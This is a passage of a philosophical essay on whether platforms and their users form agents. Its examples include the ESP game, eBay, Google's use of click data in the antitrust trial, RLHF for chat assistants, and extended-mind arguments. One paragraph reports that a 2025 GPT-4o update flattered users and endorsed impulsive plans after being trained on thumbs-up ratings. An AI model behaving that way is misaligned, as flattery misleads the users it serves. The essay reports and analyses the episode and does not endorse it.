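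Denying that the workers are autonomous is a little harsh, since they can decide which jobs to accept. The contrast between the two sites also depends on what one counts as part of the system. *Social Machinery and Intelligence* gives the example of an excavator, which is heteronomous by itself but autonomous together with its driver. By the same reasoning, Mechanical Turk together with its customers is autonomous, because the system then includes the people who set the tasks.

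Still, a Mechanical Turk customer knows what the whole job is and directs it, while no viewer directs YouTube. Mechanical Turk and its customers together therefore look less like one large agent than like thousands of separate people, each using the platform to do more than they could alone.

### Players and bidders

In the ESP game, a computer game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built, the players' goal is to score points, while the system's goal is to collect labels for images. The server pairs strangers at random and shows them the same picture. They can't communicate, and they score points when they type the same word. The easiest way to match a stranger is to type something that describes the picture, so the words they agree on make good labels. Once a pair has agreed on a word, the game forbids it for that picture, which pushes later pairs towards more specific words.

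Cristianini and colleagues write that experiments with the game showed that 5,000 people can accurately label more than 400 million images in a month. That figure is a projection. von Ahn and Dabbish, in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, found that a pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute on average. They then calculated what would happen if 5,000 people were playing at every moment of the day and night:

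2,500 pairs × 3.89 labels × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 31 days ≈ 434 million labels

That would give one word to each of the 425 million images that Google had indexed. Over four months of observation in 2003, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, or about one image for every 1,450 in Google's index. Labeling the whole index was still hypothetical in 2006, when von Ahn told an audience at Google that 5,000 simultaneous players could do it in two months, according to Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* (2006).

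The mistake does little harm to the argument, which needs only a reliable tendency towards well-labelled images. A small study provides good evidence of this. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 images, each with six labels, to 15 people who had not played the game. These judges said they would have used about five of the six labels to describe each image, and they found almost none irrelevant. It is less clear that the game was autonomous. Earlier play determined the forbidden words, and the server withdrew a picture once pairs kept passing on it, but it matched players at random and took its pictures from a stock that the researchers had collected at random. *Social Machinery and Intelligence* says the system could easily be made autonomous by having it choose images and players to get the most labelling done.

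The players can't steer the game only because they have no way to coordinate. If enough of them agreed to type "a" for every picture, they would score well and ruin the labels. Von Ahn and Dabbish guarded against this by pairing players at random and by using recorded players, who would not know the plan. A company, by contrast, becomes an agent by getting its members to coordinate.

An eBay auction also uses selfish behaviour to reach a result that the participants don't want. Cristianini and colleagues describe its goal as finding the person who will pay the most, although each bidder would prefer to keep her maximum secret and pay as little as possible. A bidder tells the site her maximum, and the site bids for her, only as high as necessary. Suppose three people would pay at most $50, $70 and $90 for a lamp. If they all enter their true maximums, the third gets the lamp for slightly more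 than $70. She would have paid the same if she had entered $80, because the runner-up's maximum determines the price, and she would have lost the lamp if she had entered $60.

Economists call the creation of such rules mechanism design. It gives the designer considerable control over what the whole system does. In the ESP game and on eBay, the system's goal therefore matches the designer's, even though it differs from the participants' goals. No comparable method exists for recommenders in general. A social network's executives may want to keep outrageous content from spreading but not know which rules or incentives would prevent it.

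### Thermostats, ant colonies and markets

Cristianini and colleagues readily accept that their definition covers many other things. *Social Machinery and Intelligence* lists thermostats, automatic doors, cells and plants as autonomous agents, and ant colonies also qualify.

Markets are harder to classify. When fishing boats come back half empty, the price of fish rises, which probably distributes the fish better than random prices would. But it is difficult to say what a market's actions are, since each price is only what some buyer and some seller agreed on. If the general movement of prices counts as an action, a fish market is an agent. If it doesn't, it is unclear why the general drift of YouTube's recommendations should count. The best answer is that a central program selects each of YouTube's recommendations, but then the program again seems to be the agent.

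A stricter definition would exclude at least some of these things. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) denies that a sunflower is an agent because, although it reliably turns to face the sun, it copes with only one narrow kind of variation. He contrasts it with a robot that sets fallen bottles upright, whatever their size, shape and position. By this test, a thermostat is probably closer to the sunflower. YouTube's recommender is closer to the robot because it deals with new videos, new viewers and changes in taste, although it can respond only by choosing what to show.

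### Is every effect a goal?

Cristianini and colleagues identify a system's goal using the management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does (*What is cybernetics?*, 2002). The maxim suits them because it allows a platform to have a purpose that nobody intended.

Taken literally, the maxim gives systems far too many purposes, because it counts their side effects and failures as purposes. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, which is obviously not what they are for. Similarly, he notes that a cancer hospital may cure only two thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can.

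The requirement to do better than random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose YouTube's recommender gets people to watch for longer than random recommendations would, and every extra minute uses electricity. Its choices then also use more electricity than random ones, so by the definition, using electricity is also one of its goals.

To test whether a recommender's goal is watch time or electricity use, engineers could add videos that hold viewers just as well but take more electricity to play. A recommender aiming at watch time would have no reason to prefer them. A system's goal is better understood as the outcome its choices keep producing when circumstances change, including when its usual means stop working. This makes goals harder to establish, because an observer has to know what the system would do as well as what it has done. Pettit requires something similar of an agent. He describes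 strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a child from drowning, and notes that we cannot tell from how they are organised what they would have done as a group if there had been a life raft.

The test also counts against the claim in *Social Machinery and Intelligence* that if a system is designed to settle into a Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium is its goal. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no participant can do better by changing only their own behaviour. A system can tend towards such a state without aiming at it. For example, two petrol stations in a price war may be in a Nash equilibrium in which both lose money, but it would be strange to say that losing money is the pair's goal.

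Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* reports that many of Alexander's readers defended a milder version of the maxim. In this version, when a system keeps failing at its official purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether a hidden purpose at which it succeeds matters more. Alexander agrees, but objects that the slogan presents this as the only possible explanation. The milder version is sensible advice about organisations, but it gives less support to the theory of social machines, because such a hidden purpose would normally belong to the people who decline to change the system.

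Beer himself granted that it is the observer who ascribes a purpose to a system. After a long wait for his garage to get spare parts, he remarked that for the manufacturer the supply system might exist to save money on stock, while for him it existed to not supply parts. If purposes depend on the observer in this way, his maxim can't establish that a platform has a goal of its own.

### Whose goal is it?

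Even if YouTube's recommender clearly pursues watch time, its owner may have given it that goal. Cristianini and colleagues don't think this matters for autonomy, because the system still chooses its own actions. When they introduce recommenders, they say the system pursues an externally set goal, perhaps to increase traffic and advertising revenue. But in their conclusion, they say the goals of such systems are emergent, are not the ones their designers intended, and may drift as new participants join.

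Both descriptions can be true if they are about different things. Engineers choose a target, such as clicks, because they can measure it. The designers may want people to see relevant and beneficial videos, and viewers may want an entertaining half hour. If the system then fills the page with junk that people click on and regret, it achieves something neither group wanted. This is probably the strongest reason for calling the goal the system's own, since it doesn't seem to belong to anybody else.

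The fact that a recommender does something nobody wanted isn't a very strong reason to call it an agent. A clock that gains five minutes a day also does something nobody wanted, and we call that a fault. The recommender differs from the clock only if it adjusts its behavior to keep reaching a particular result. If the engineers removed one kind of junk and the system found another kind that drew as many clicks, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing clicks. If an echo chamber disappeared after a small change to the page and nothing in the system worked to restore it, the echo chamber would be just an effect, not a goal.

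Even a system that steers toward a target does not set that target. If YouTube's managers replaced clicks with watch time, the recommender would pursue watch time. Cristianini and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they say that such a system is often not controlled by any other system, including its designer. The designer may be unable to predict or dictate particular recommendations, but can still change what the software rewards or turn it off. A company's board, by contrast, can revise the company's goals from within.

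### Alphabet and Google Search

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an agent on nearly every theory that allows for group agents, and it has a good claim to meet List and Pettit's three conditions. It also has what Pettit calls a voice, a source of statements that the members accept as speaking for the group. When the board announces that the company intends to buy another firm, the announcement creates that intention rather than reporting an existing one, so the company can't say later that it was mistaken about what it intended. Pettit thinks this is how groups become able to make commitments.

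Nobody can speak for Google Search and its users as a group. A Google spokesperson speaks for the company, and nobody can make promises on behalf of everyone who uses the search engine. The users also have no shared procedure for making decisions. They never adopted the ranking software and can't amend it, which counts against treating it as their procedure, even though it combines their clicks into a result that, unlike the verdict of an opinion poll, has effects. The software also lacks a check for consistency. To avoid the discursive dilemma, Pettit recommends that members compare each new vote with their earlier ones and reopen the question if the votes conflict. A search engine can show pages praising coffee to one person and pages condemning it to another, and no one has to reconcile them.

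Pettit accepts that ant colonies and beehives are agents, but he adds that human beings form a group agent only if they take part knowingly, at least in the sense of foreseeing that their actions will contribute to what the group does. They need not want this, just as a climber who foresees a risk to his health need not want the risk. This requirement contradicts the theory of social machines, since Cristianini and colleagues say that participants need be neither willing nor aware.

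Pettit's reason is that we regard what people do for a group as something they could in principle have to answer for, not as a reflex. He acknowledges that this is more an assumption than an argument. A person can also click on a video deliberately without knowing that the click will affect what strangers see. Many people now do know that their clicks shape what platforms show, so some users would meet the requirement and others would not. It would be odd if YouTube and its viewers came closer to being a group agent whenever more viewers learned how recommendations work. The missing voice and the missing procedure are better reasons for excluding them.

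List's conditions don't include awareness, and he allows that people may contribute to a group agent's actions without knowing it. His conditions therefore give a different result from Pettit's fuller account, as the table shows.

| | Alphabet | Search software and its data | Search and its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-driven agent (Cristianini and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes, if users count as parts |
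| Beliefs, goals and action (List) | yes | arguably, in a simple form | perhaps, but only through the software |
| Knowing members and a common voice (Pettit) | yes | no human members | no |

The software's estimates of what people want work somewhat like beliefs, and its target works somewhat like a desire. Both are in the software, so the users seem to add only evidence. If so, the search engine fits List's conditions better as an artificial agent that many people influence than as a group agent to which they belong.

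The theories can also disagree about who did something. Suppose Alphabet's board resolves that YouTube should stop promoting miracle cures. Engineers remove the videos they know about, but viewers click on new ones and the recommender promotes those. On Pettit's account, the company tried to stop the promotion and partly failed, and no second group agent worked against it. On the account of Cristianini and colleagues, another agent, made up partly of the viewers, kept pursuing engagement. On either account the company bears some responsibility, because it could have changed the recommender's target or switched it off.

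## How much of what a platform does comes from its users?

Cristianini and colleagues include users in a platform because its software could not do its job without them. The best evidence on how far this is true of Google Search comes from a lawsuit that the US Justice Department and a group of states filed in 2020, accusing Google of illegally maintaining a monopoly in web search. The two sides disagreed about how much of Google's quality comes from user-side data, which records what people searched for, what Google showed them and what they did with it. The government argued that rivals could not catch up without such data, while Google credited its engineering. Both sides had a stake in the answer, but the trial also made public documents that Google's staff had written for one another.

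### Ten links and a click

In one of these documents, a slide presentation, Google staff described search as a two-way exchange. Software scores the possible results for a query and returns a page, and users' reactions to that page give Google information in return. A click may show that an image was more useful than a web page, for instance, and a long look may show that a panel of facts was interesting. Google logs these actions and looks for patterns in them. The staff described this exchange as the most effective way Google learns, though not the only one.

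Their main example was the traditional page of ten blue links. Showing someone ten links amounts to asking which one is best. The titles and snippets give the person the background needed to answer, which they do by clicking. Google's bland design, which people had mocked, made those clicks easy to interpret. By contrast, a card about fleas invited people to tap for more without making clear what they would get, so a tap revealed little about what they wanted.

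In another presentation, the engineer Eric Lehman told his Google colleagues that the company's software barely understood documents. Google instead watched how people reacted to a document and treated a good reaction as a sign that the document was good. Each searcher therefore benefited from earlier searchers and helped later ones. Lehman added that the method failed when a page was new, recently changed or rarely shown, because few people had reacted to it.

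Lehman admitted that he was simplifying grossly. Google also partly determines what people click, since they can choose only from the results it shows them and tend to favour those near the top. Clicks can't help Google identify the best page on a subject if that page never appears among the ten results.

### Navboost, Glue and Instant Glue

Google turns these reactions into rankings in several ways. Judge Amit Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes one of them, Navboost, which is essentially a giant table of the pages people clicked on after each query. If most people who search for "passport renewal" skip the first result and choose the third, the table gives Google a reason to move the third one up. Since 2017 Google has trained Navboost on 13 months of data. Microsoft's Bing has so many fewer users that it would need more than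 17 years to collect as much.

Glue extends the method to everything else on the page, such as maps, images and panels of facts. It combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes into a common measure, so that Google can compare a row of pictures with an ordinary link and decide whether and where to show the pictures.

Instant Glue uses only the last 24 hours of data, with a delay of about ten minutes. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) gives an example from Google's files. Someone who searches for "nice pictures" normally wants attractive images, but on the day of the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice, most people who typed those words wanted news and photographs from the city. Instant Glue can detect such a change from users' behavior and remove the usual row of images without any engineer having to know about the attack.

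Users also affect search results before Google ranks them. The District Court found that Google uses websites' popularity to decide which to visit and how often, and uses past queries to check that its index covers what people look for. Google also gets information about spelling when someone misspells a word and then retypes it correctly.

Newer components need less of this data. The older ranking signals drew on up to a trillion examples, and the newer ones on about a billion. The newer signals learn general patterns of language, which they can apply to queries that nobody has typed before, whereas Navboost helps only where people have already clicked. Google built some of its large language models without any user-side data. But Mehta found that the new systems had not replaced Navboost, and that no witness claimed language models could yet replace user data. That testimony dates from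 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since, so users may well contribute less to Google's rankings now.

### Retraining Google on less data

Edward Fox, a computer scientist who testified for Google, tried to measure the value of user data by removing most of it. Google retrained six of its ranking components, including Navboost, on the amount of data that Bing was estimated to have. It then ran the original and retrained versions on a sample of mobile queries, and human raters scored the top five results.

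The retrained version scored 0.113 points lower, with a margin of error of 0.117, so the true effect could have been zero. Google's lead over Bing on the same measure was 3.924 points, give or take 0.328. Dividing the first difference by the second gives Fox's conclusion:

0.113 ÷ 3.924 ≈ 2.9% of the quality gap

Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point. The loss of data lowered it by about a quarter of that amount.

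Oard, the government's expert, replied that Fox had left out much of what user data does. Google chose the six components for their effect on the ranking of ordinary web links, not for their effect on spelling correction, indexing or search features such as images and video. Fox never stated that Glue was among them. This omission matters because the score covers the top five results of any kind, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 from the top down. If a map and a row of images fill the first two places, the ordinary links below them account for only about a third of the total weight, so retraining their ranking can't change the score much.

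The experiment also used a frozen copy of Google, which received no fresh clicks, so it could not test what Instant Glue contributes during an event like the Nice attack. The raters might have missed the difference anyway, because Google's staff had noted that raters tend to undervalue fresh results. When Oard looked separately at rare queries, he found a substantial effect even in Fox's data.

Oard also argued that the measured gap between Google and Bing was too large. Google tunes its components on the same kind of rating that the test used, and Bing does not. The raters also saw mobile pages, although Bing is better on desktop computers. These objections are reasonable, but they matter less than the omissions. Even if the true gap were only two points, the measured effect of the data would be less than 6% of it.

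The District Court gave Fox's experiment little weight. Mehta reasoned that if Google could do nearly as well with Bing's data, it would not pay to store so much more, and it would have followed up the result outside the courtroom. Important Google employees had never heard of the study. Google's spending on storage shows that the data is worth more to Google than it costs to keep, but at Google's scale a very small improvement could justify the expense. Mehta's better argument is that Google's engineers spent years designing the six components with the help of user data, and retraining the finished components on less data doesn't undo that help. For example, engineers use queries that get poor results to work out what the software is missing.

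There is also a more basic reason why the 2.9% is not the users' share of Google Search: Fox compared a lot of data with less data, never with none. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records that Oard, in cross-examination, recalled the reduction as roughly twentyfold. A pollster who interviews 1,000 people instead of 20,000 will usually get almost the same result, but it still comes from the people interviewed. Fox's experiment is decent evidence that Google could lose most of its clicks without much harm to its ordinary links, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if Google had never had any clicks.

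Oard also conceded that an enormous number of other factors affect search quality, and that he didn't know whether doubling Bing's data would improve it noticeably. He agreed that Google had overtaken AltaVista, the leading search engine of the late 1990s, when Google had less user data. Google's advantages then included PageRank, which ranks a page by the links that lead to it. But website owners make those links, so PageRank also relies on human choices, though not those of people searching.

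### Popular and rare queries

Rare queries matter because there are so many of them. An economist who testified for the government examined 3.7 million different search phrases and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

In *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2023) studied rare and popular queries separately, with the help of Cliqz, a small German search engine. They sorted a week of queries from April 2020 into five groups by frequency, from the most common 0.2% to the least common 75%, and drew 1,000 queries from each. Cliqz then used the same algorithm to produce results with twelve different amounts of user data, from all of it down to a thousandth.

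To simulate a smaller amount, Cliqz multiplied the number of recorded clicks on each page by the chosen fraction and rounded down. This has very different effects on pages with many clicks and pages with few:

| Clicks on record | With half the data | With a tenth | With a hundredth | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a hundredth of the click data, Cliqz can still tell that a page with 10,000 clicks for a query is popular, but a page with ten clicks is missing from its records.

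Human assessors rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them. More data improved the results substantially for rare queries and hardly at all for popular ones. With all its data, Cliqz roughly matched Google on popular queries, so its algorithm can't have been much worse than Google's. Google's overall advantage came from the rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic.

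This is cleaner evidence than Fox's, because the researchers varied the data over a wide range and were not trying to win a lawsuit. But users were not the only source of the information in Cliqz's click data. Cliqz collected the clicks through its own browser and a browser extension, which recorded searches on any search engine, including Google. A click on a Google result reflected both the user's preference and Google's selection of the page, so Cliqz was learning partly from its competitors' algorithms.

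Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's logs to estimate how much additional data is worth to a larger search engine. They followed queries that Bing had never seen before and measured how often people clicked on a result as the same query came in again and again. The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. If n is that number, and a and b are constants:

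click rate ≈ a + b × log(n)

Under this formula, each improvement of the same size takes ten times as much data as the last, so going from 100 searches to 1,000 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Allcott and colleagues calculated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

They call this part of their work speculative because it depends on strong assumptions. It also covers only desktop computers, where Bing already does well, and the gain could be larger on phones, where Bing has very few users. Microsoft provided the logs. Three of the five researchers had worked for its research division, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

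The three results fit together fairly well. A search engine that already has an enormous number of clicks gains little from more of them, except on queries that few people have made. One person's click therefore makes no noticeable difference to the results of a search that thousands have made, but if only four people have made it, one click could decide what the fifth sees first. In the earlier example, Eve's boredom with a video about knots changed what Fay saw because the site had so few viewers.

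### Data without the users

Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law by paying companies such as Apple to make it the exclusive default search engine. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in September, set out the remedies. One requires Google to share user data with qualified competitors. These competitors will get the data behind Glue, including Navboost's clicks, and the clicks and queries Google uses to train RankEmbed, one of its newer ranking models. They will not get the models or the ranking signals Google derives from the data.

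The order therefore treats the record of users' behaviour as an asset that Google can hand over separately. The record stays useful without Google's ranking software or the users themselves. But it goes out of date, and competitors would need fresh information to retrain their systems, so Mehta required Google to provide the data at least twice, up to a limit he had yet to set.

Google objected that a competitor could use the data to train a language model that mimics Google's rankings. Mehta thought this fear exaggerated, since the competitor would still have to build most of a search engine itself. The objection is also a little awkward for Google, because if the data would let someone else reproduce its rankings, much of what the ranking software does must be recoverable from the data. That need not contradict Fox's result. The data behind Glue includes the results Google displayed as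 well as users' reactions to them, so a competitor that learned from it would be copying both Google and its users.

The court entered its final judgment in December 2025. Mehta's accompanying *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) required competitors to show every year that they still qualify. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. It called the data proprietary information it could never recover, according to PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they’re forced to'* (2026). In May, Mehta refused for the time being because any sharing was still months away. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* adds that the government must give 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and that Google can then ask again.

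In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed in October, the US Department of Justice defended the order and asked the appeals court to reconsider Mehta's refusal to ban Google's payments for default placement. The court could still overturn the order. It will hear the case in January 2027, as Perlman (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*.

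The European Union has gone further. In July 2026 the European Commission specified which data on queries, clicks, views and rankings Google must share, and included AI services that search the web as recipients, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that competitors will receive daily records and that Google lost its bid to have more than 90% of unique queries removed. Klein and colleagues' results suggest that data matters most for these queries. Google has challenged this order too. If the order stands, Google must begin sharing by January 2027 (Cybernews, *Google takes EU to court over data access*).

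### How ratings train a chat assistant

Chat assistants depend on users in a different way. A company first trains a language model to predict text, most of it from the web. The District Court found that neither Google nor its competitors used search clicks at this stage. Google had considered using them for its Gemini models but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost.

People's judgments come in afterwards, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form, it has four steps:

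1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the company trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many other prompts, and people rank these answers from best to worst.
3. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people ranked higher.
4. The company adjusts the first model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

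The reward model turns rankings into numbers. If it gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred by a person. If A scores one point more than B, A's chance is about 73%. Once the company has trained the reward model, it can use the model to score millions of new answers that no human has read.

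A small number of people can therefore have a large effect. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Unlike ordinary users, though, the contractors followed OpenAI's written instructions about what counts as a good answer, much as workers on Mechanical Turk follow a customer's.

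Ordinary users have more influence when a company trains a model on their ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, and a model can please them by flattery or even manipulation as well as by being right.

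ChatGPT's sycophancy can't be attributed to its users alone. OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish a test that separated their effects. Users supplied the ratings but had no say in how OpenAI used them, including how much weight it gave them. OpenAI also released the update after some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

Ratings are harder to separate from a chat assistant than clicks are from a search engine. Google could delete a row from Navboost's table of clicks and see what changed. Training on ratings makes small changes to a vast number of parameters, so it leaves no equivalent row to delete. To measure what a particular group of users contributed, a company would generally have to retrain the model without their ratings.

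### Retraining on live behaviour

Some companies retrain a model on users' behaviour while it is in use. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a code editor, described how they did this for Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company released a new version of the model, recorded which suggestions people accepted, and used this data to train the next version. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

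In a simplified example, Cursor's engineers gave the model a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepted, −0.25 for one that the user rejected, and 0 for making no suggestion. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's new model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor reported that the model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

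This kind of training needs reactions to what the current model does, so old records are of limited use. Navboost can learn from year-old clicks, but Cursor's model needed people to keep using it. A competitor that bought last year's data would have missed much of the benefit.

In this formula, programmers determine p by accepting some suggestions and rejecting others, while the company determines the threshold. If its engineers changed the rewards to 0.9 and −0.1, the model would do best by interrupting whenever the chance of acceptance was above 10%. The same programmers, with the same preferences, would then see many more suggestions that they didn't want.

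## Does giving feedback make a person part of the system?

Programmers who use Cursor change its model by accepting some suggestions and rejecting others, but a person can change a thing without being part of it. Similarly, the sun causes a greenhouse to warm but is not part of it, unlike the glass that traps the heat.

List applies this distinction to people in a footnote, writing that humans often constitute group agents but typically have only a causal relation to AI systems. When a company decides to build a factory, the decision consists of what its directors and staff do. An AI system needs people to design and start it, but it may then run with little or no help from them. List compares its designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but are not responsible for what the children do as adults.

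Platforms fit neither description neatly. Users don't make up Google Search the way directors make up a board, because a program computes each ranking and would still compute one tonight if nobody had clicked on anything today. But users are not much like parents either, because the system still depends on what they do. Google's Instant Glue relies on the last 24 hours of user behaviour, so it would soon run out of recent data if people stopped searching. List mentions hybrid systems, such as drones with remote pilots, but sets them aside.

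### Notebooks and other people

Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar boundary since Clark and Chalmers asked, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. One of their examples is the game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Mentally turning a shape 90 degrees takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit.

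Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They expect us to agree that the implant's work would be part of the player's thinking, and they argue that it is then arbitrary to exclude the button because it is outside the skull. Under their parity principle, something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would count as thinking if it happened in the head.

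Clark and Chalmers extend the idea to memory with a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook, including the address of a museum. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, because he always has it with him, can easily consult it and trusts what he finds there. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person could do the same job, so a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals.

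Clark and Chalmers also distinguish things that are "in the loop" from things at the far end of a long causal chain. Otto's notebook guides him now, so if the address in it were wrong, he would walk to the wrong street. The teacher who taught him to read also affects his walk, but only through what Otto learned. A click that changes today's rankings is more like the notebook, while a forum post from 2009 that a company used to train a chat assistant is more like the teacher.

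Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject the inference that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. They joke that Clark would have to say a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract are closely coupled to it, but they are not part of the muscle.

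Adams and Aizawa think whether something belongs to a mind depends on what goes on inside that thing. They hold that a cognitive process must involve some content that doesn't get its meaning from social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook gives an address only because people agree on what letters and numerals stand for, whereas his thoughts don't need such an agreement to have meaning.

They are right that being coupled to a system doesn't make something part of it, so users aren't part of a platform just because they and its software constantly affect each other. Their own proposal is less of an obstacle to including people. It excludes the notebook because ink has no meaning of its own, but people's thoughts do, so it gives no reason to deny that a person's thinking could be part of a larger process.

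### People as a machine's components

Smart, in *Human-Extended Machine Cognition* (2018), turns the extended mind around. Clark and Chalmers describe devices that become part of a person's thinking, and Smart describes people who become part of a machine's. He sets three requirements:

- The process is one that we would be prepared to call cognitive.
- People and technology carry it out together.
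- The technology has most of the control over how they work together.

Without the requirement about control, anyone who did sums on a calculator might count as a component of the calculator.

Smart imagines a computer that hands one of its subroutines to a person, who returns the same results in the same time as the usual circuits. If a backup processor had done this work, everyone would regard the processor as part of the system. The person does the same work, so Smart concludes that the person is part of the system too. He argues similarly about Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classified photographs of galaxies by shape. If software took over the job, we would count the software as part of the system that did the classifying, so we should count the volunteers as part of it too.

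His best example is a system for identifying birds that the computer scientist Steve Branson and others built. Few people could name an indigo bunting from a photograph, and this was difficult for the software of the time too, but almost anyone can see whether a bird has a blue belly or a cone-shaped beak. The software examines the photograph and, unless it can already identify the bird with confidence, asks people the question that would narrow down the species most. It then uses their answer to choose the next question. If four species are equally likely and two of them have blue bellies, asking about the belly halves the list, but asking about the beak doesn't help if all four have the same kind.

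The comparison with a backup processor proves less than Smart needs. A bakery that grinds its own flour has a mill among its parts, but an independent mill down the road isn't part of the bakery just because it supplies identical flour. The independent mill is excluded because its owner decides how to run it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the requirement about control, which Smart concedes is perhaps the most problematic of the three.

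A searcher is a borderline case by this standard. Google chooses the ten links, and its own staff observed that showing them amounts to asking the searcher which is best. But she began the search for her own purposes and can leave without answering. A search engine that placed an untested page third to find out whether people liked it would be closer to the bird system.

The searcher and the bird-watchers also provide different kinds of information. Someone who says that a bird has a blue belly is reporting on the bird, while a click is partly a judgment about a page and partly evidence about the person who clicked. A thermostat takes readings from a room without the room becoming part of it. When a user gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer, the company learns little except that the user liked it, and in that respect the user is more like the room.

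### Does the influence run both ways?

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test based on experiments in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Biologists who want to know whether a nerve cell is part of the mechanism by which a worm crawls can stimulate or silence the cell and watch for a change in the crawling. They can also make the worm crawl and watch for a change in the cell. In the version that Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate, three conditions are together enough to show that what a component X does is relevant to what a system S does:

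1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to what X does changes what S does.
3. Some change to what S does changes what X does.

This is called mutual manipulability. An insurance company's claims handlers clearly meet this condition. If they start approving doubtful claims, the company pays out more, and if the company starts insuring boats, the handlers have to process claims for sunken boats.

But customers also meet the last two conditions. When the insurer raises its prices, some customers leave, and if enough of them leave, the insurer may lower its prices again. Only the condition that X is part of S excludes them, and whether a person is part of a firm or platform is what is in dispute. The condition doesn't raise this problem for the worm, because anyone with a microscope can see that the cell is inside it.

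In *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, Krickel finds that the mutual manipulability test can't settle by itself whether thinking extends beyond the brain. Gillett and colleagues (2022) discuss the general danger of "cognitive bloat", in which a mind is taken to include everything that affects it. A theory of platforms that counted every cause as a part would have the same fault, since it would have to include the electricity company and the weather.

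*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) explains that the test also has an internal problem. A clean experiment would have to change the whole and see whether the part changed as a result, which is impossible because a whole can't do anything different unless some of its parts do. For example, nobody can make an insurer pay more claims and then separately check whether this affected its staff.

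Craver and colleagues therefore revised the test. They now treat an activity as a process with an input and an output, and count as constituents whatever lies on the causal path between the two. When someone touches a worm on the head, it backs away. The touch is the input, the backward movement is the output, and certain nerve cells and muscles lie between them. Three results would establish that a particular cell is one of the constituents:

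- When biologists touch the worm but block the cell, the backward movement changes or doesn't happen.
- When they stimulate the cell, the worm backs away.
- When they touch the worm and it backs away, they can detect the cell's activity.

The cell's activity also has to be of the same kind, and of roughly comparable strength, in all three experiments.

This version is more useful for platforms because it requires us to specify a process. Craver and colleagues insist that a mechanism is always a mechanism for doing something, so there is no "mechanism of the worm". Google Search does at least two relevant things. One is answering queries, which begins when someone types a few words and ends a moment later when the results appear. No user does anything in between, because earlier searchers have already finished and the software uses only the record they left.

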